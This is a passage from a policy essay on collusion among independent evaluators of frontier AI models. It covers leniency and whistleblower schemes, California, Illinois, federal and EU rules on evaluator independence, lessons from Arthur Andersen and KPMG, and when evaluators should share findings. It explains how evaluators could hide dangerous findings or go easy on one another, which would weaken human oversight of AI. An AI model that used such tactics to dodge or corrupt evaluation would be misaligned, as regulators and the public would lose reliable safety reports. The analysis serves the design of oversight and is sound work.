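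The program would probably work less well among evaluators. Close friends may each think the other almost certainly won't confess. An evaluator who confesses may also lose friends and future work throughout the field. If these losses amount to as much as $1 million, silence remains worthwhile until q reaches about 37%. Evaluators also have little to fear unless someone first creates serious penalties, whereas cartel members fear prison and lawsuits from customers.

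Immunity is least effective against mutual leniency, because two evaluators that have never discussed sparing each other may not think they have anything to confess. The program should exclude any evaluator that organized the collusion, and it should grant each evaluator immunity only once, so that none can repeatedly profit from colluding and then confess.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee can expose concealment even when an auditor's leaders want to keep it quiet. California's AB 1405, a law that will require AI auditors to register with the state, offers such employees some protection. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), if employees have reasonable cause to believe that a registered auditor is breaking the law, it may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the registry, or retaliate against them for doing so.

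As worded, the protection covers people who report their own employer. If someone at one evaluator reports misconduct at another, their employer might punish them for damaging a useful relationship, and the clause would not clearly forbid this. The registry must accept reports from anyone, but that requirement does not stop an employer from firing someone for making one.

Legal protection for whistleblowers is even weaker in a small field. If one of four researchers on a confidential evaluation reported concealment, the other three could easily guess who it was. Other evaluators could then refuse to hire the whistleblower, even if the law made the current employer keep them. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases, which helps compensate them for a damaged career. A similar reward for exposing evaluators would need its own fund, because fines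 on small nonprofits would bring in too little.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, instead protects developers' employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. They may take evidence of serious danger or lawbreaking to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients, so the act would not clearly have protected the OpenAI researchers for discussing their concerns with METR. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect people who report violations in good faith, which may help an auditor's employee who reports that an audit broke the rules.

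### What the laws cover

Most laws and proposals on AI evaluators concern their independence from developers. The table summarizes the main ones.

| Law or proposal | Independence rule | Who enforces it | Sanction for the evaluator | Dates | Ties between evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No operational or management dependence on the assessed party; pay may not depend on results | Government Operations Agency | Suspension or loss of designation | Criteria and procedures due by January 1, 2028 | Not mentioned, but the general rule on conflicts could cover them |
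| California AB 1405 | No relationship likely to impair independence or objectivity | The same agency; the state accountancy board for accountants | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | Registration required from January 1, 2029 | Not mentioned, but the wording could cover some |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other | Attorney General | None in the act; developers face fines | In force January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | No restriction |
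| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state selects expert-led evaluators | The state | None in Kalkar and colleagues' summary | Passed in May 2026 | None in the same summary |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Independence from "the artificial intelligence industry" | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Loss of license | Licensing rules due 180 days after enactment | Depends on those rules |
| EU code of practice | Developers should use independent outside evaluators | European AI Office, against developers | None in the code | Published July 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Not covered |

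#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). CNBC reported that Anthropic had supported both bills and that OpenAI endorsed them on the day of the signing. Clear rules also help companies that want credible evaluations, so the developers' support doesn't show that the laws are weak.

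*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and requires the Government Operations Agency to write procedures for suspending or ending it. The agency must consider false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation, security lapses and any conduct that reasonably calls an IVO's integrity into question. Those grounds would cover a proven agreement to hide a finding. But developers don't have to hire an IVO, so losing the designation harms an IVO only to the extent that customers value it.

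IVOs may charge market rates and must report each year any funding changes that affect their independence. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups are sensible for technical standards, but the agency should be careful about letting the same people write the grounds for suspending evaluators.

AB 1405 has more force because, from 2029, nobody may sell a covered audit without registering. Covered audits are those of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of an unreleased model would probably not count, so an evaluator removed from the registry might still be able to run one.

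Legislators weakened AB 1405's rules on changing jobs before they passed it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only stops individuals from seeking, negotiating for or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. A company's former employees must wait 12 months before auditing work in which they had a material role.

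An auditor may not have a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that could reasonably impair its independence. This wording is broad enough to include a close friendship with a developer's staff. It might also include a tie to another evaluator, for instance when the auditor must judge whether a developer was right to rely on that evaluator's test. An auditor may not judge its own earlier work, but the law does not specifically stop a friend at another organization from judging it.

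One evaluator's review of another isn't a covered audit, because the law concerns AI systems and the controls around them. But the agency may adopt further standards of independence, so it could require registered auditors to disclose ties to one another without a new law.

Before removing an auditor from the registry, the agency must explain why and give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. This protects honest auditors, but some violations can't be fixed. If an auditor hid a danger until after a model's release, correcting its report won't undo the release. The law has no penalties lighter than removal, although the agency may be able to add some through its own rules.

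#### Illinois and other states

The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the only state that requires audits of large frontier developers. The yearly audits check whether a developer follows the law and has adequate internal controls. A developer that fails to arrange one can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The Illinois act has no penalty for an auditor that conceals what it finds, though fraud laws might apply.

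Illinois's rule on financial interests could also miss an important conflict. It clearly bars an auditor from owning shares in a developer, but it is less clear whether a joint sales group like the one between Accenture and Anthropic counts as a "financial interest in the other party". California's rule refers directly to business relationships, so it would be easier to apply to such a group.

The Illinois General Assembly required each audit report to list the staff involved and any conflicts of interest. It also let developers bar auditors from taking notes or keeping copies. This protects trade secrets, but it could remove the evidence needed to show that an auditor saw a problem and left it out of the report. California requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least 10 years. Illinois could protect both trade secrets and evidence by having auditors leave their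 notes in a sealed archive that only the state could open.

Connecticut's pilot will let the state choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own standards of risk, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Five organizations form only ten pairs, so Connecticut could easily ask each applicant about its ties to the others. The state could also reward good work with a place in the pilot and drop an evaluator whose reports prove unreliable.

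Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary license for organizations that show they are independent of the AI industry.

#### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO. To count among the largest, a developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

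An IVO's lead assessor would have to certify that each report omitted no material information and that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. The IVO would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would leave the developer less room to bargain over a finding before officials saw it. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer receives the auditor's report first and has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

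The bill requires the government to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risks. The IVO can keep its license only if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. Fathom, which helped draft the bill, praises the power to revoke a license when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field".

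This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to report what they find. It also removes the need to prove collusion, since an IVO could lose its license whether it hid the danger or missed it honestly. But a mistake that nobody knew how to avoid could then ruin a careful IVO. IVOs might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make serious warnings harder to notice. And if several IVOs made the same error, the government might have to revoke all their licenses at once.

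Commerce Department officials would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest. The bill doesn't define the AI industry, so officials could count commercial evaluators as part of it and restrict ties among them, or they could limit the rule to developers and their suppliers. The bill's section on transparency sets civil penalties for developers of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

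These powers would achieve little without enough staff to use them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, makes that criticism in its title. The post also notes that the bill would stop states from passing new laws on third-party auditing of frontier developers. If Congress didn't address ties between evaluators, states might be unable to add their own rules.

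#### The European Union

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to test their models and also have independent external evaluators test them. Evaluators need relevant expertise and adequate security, and must agree to protect confidential information. Signing the code is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

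A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable because there are so few evaluators, but it also means that disqualifying an evaluator for misconduct could leave some models with no outside evaluation.

### When a field can't afford to lose a member

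Accounting shows how hard it is to set a penalty that is more than a small fine but does not destroy the firm. In June 2001, Arthur Andersen agreed to pay the SEC $7 million over its audits of Waste Management. The payment was less than 0.1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue that year, about $9.3 billion, and the next case against the firm helped to destroy it.

In March 2002, federal prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice because its employees had shredded documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. Clients had started leaving before the charges, so the prosecution was not the only cause of the collapse. About 28,000 people had worked for Andersen in the United States, and most had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005, too late to save the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction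 because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

Only four firms could now audit most of the largest companies. In August 2005, one of them, KPMG, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in taxes. Prosecutors charged the firm but agreed to drop the case if it paid $456 million, limited its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. Many observers thought the prosecutors wanted to avoid another collapse like Andersen's. KPMG survived, and the charge was later dismissed.

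Prosecutors also charged individual KPMG employees. Sanctioning individuals is in principle a good way to punish misconduct without closing a firm, but it works only if they get a fair hearing. The prosecutors had pressed KPMG to stop paying its employees' legal fees, and a judge dismissed the charges against 13 of them because this had violated their rights.

AI oversight could face the same dilemma sooner, because so few evaluators can test unreleased models. Removing one could even make collusion easier for the rest. In the earlier example of random pairing, mutual leniency could last only if each evaluator had at most six possible partners. With eight evaluators, each has seven, so leniency breaks down. If an oversight body revokes one license, each remaining evaluator has six, and leniency can last.

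Evaluators may also realize that the oversight body needs their testing too much to close them, and then they will not take the threat of revocation seriously. An oversight body therefore needs penalties that let testing continue. It could suspend an evaluator's biology work but not its cybersecurity work, replace its leaders, or put a monitor inside it, as prosecutors did at KPMG. It could also train and license new evaluators before it has to remove an existing one.

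### When strict rules prevent useful contact

Rules against collusion could also stop evaluators from helping each other. If an evaluator discovers that its test environment has an unintended connection to the internet, as Irregular's did, it should warn others quickly. But if every private conversation between evaluators looks suspicious, its lawyers may advise it not to.

A very broad rule on relationships, like an overly strict register of ties, could leave too few people to do the work. AB 1405 requires audit teams to have enough expertise, so an auditor might struggle to satisfy both rules if officials treated every friendship as disqualifying.

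Sharing methods can make evaluators more accurate, but it can also make them miss the same faults. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of faults and the correlation between their misses is 0.25, so that both miss the same 8% of faults. They then exchange their best tests, which makes each more accurate but raises the correlation to 0.5. If each now misses 12% of faults, both miss the same 6.7% or so, and sharing has helped. If each still misses 15%, that overlap is about 8.6%, and they would have done better working separately.

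An oversight body could encourage evaluators to share safety warnings immediately and publish their general methods. But two evaluators checking the same model should submit their findings before discussing them with each other. For other private discussions about an active evaluation, evaluators would only need to send the oversight body a short, dated note, which would let an inspector later tell a technical warning from a request for silence.
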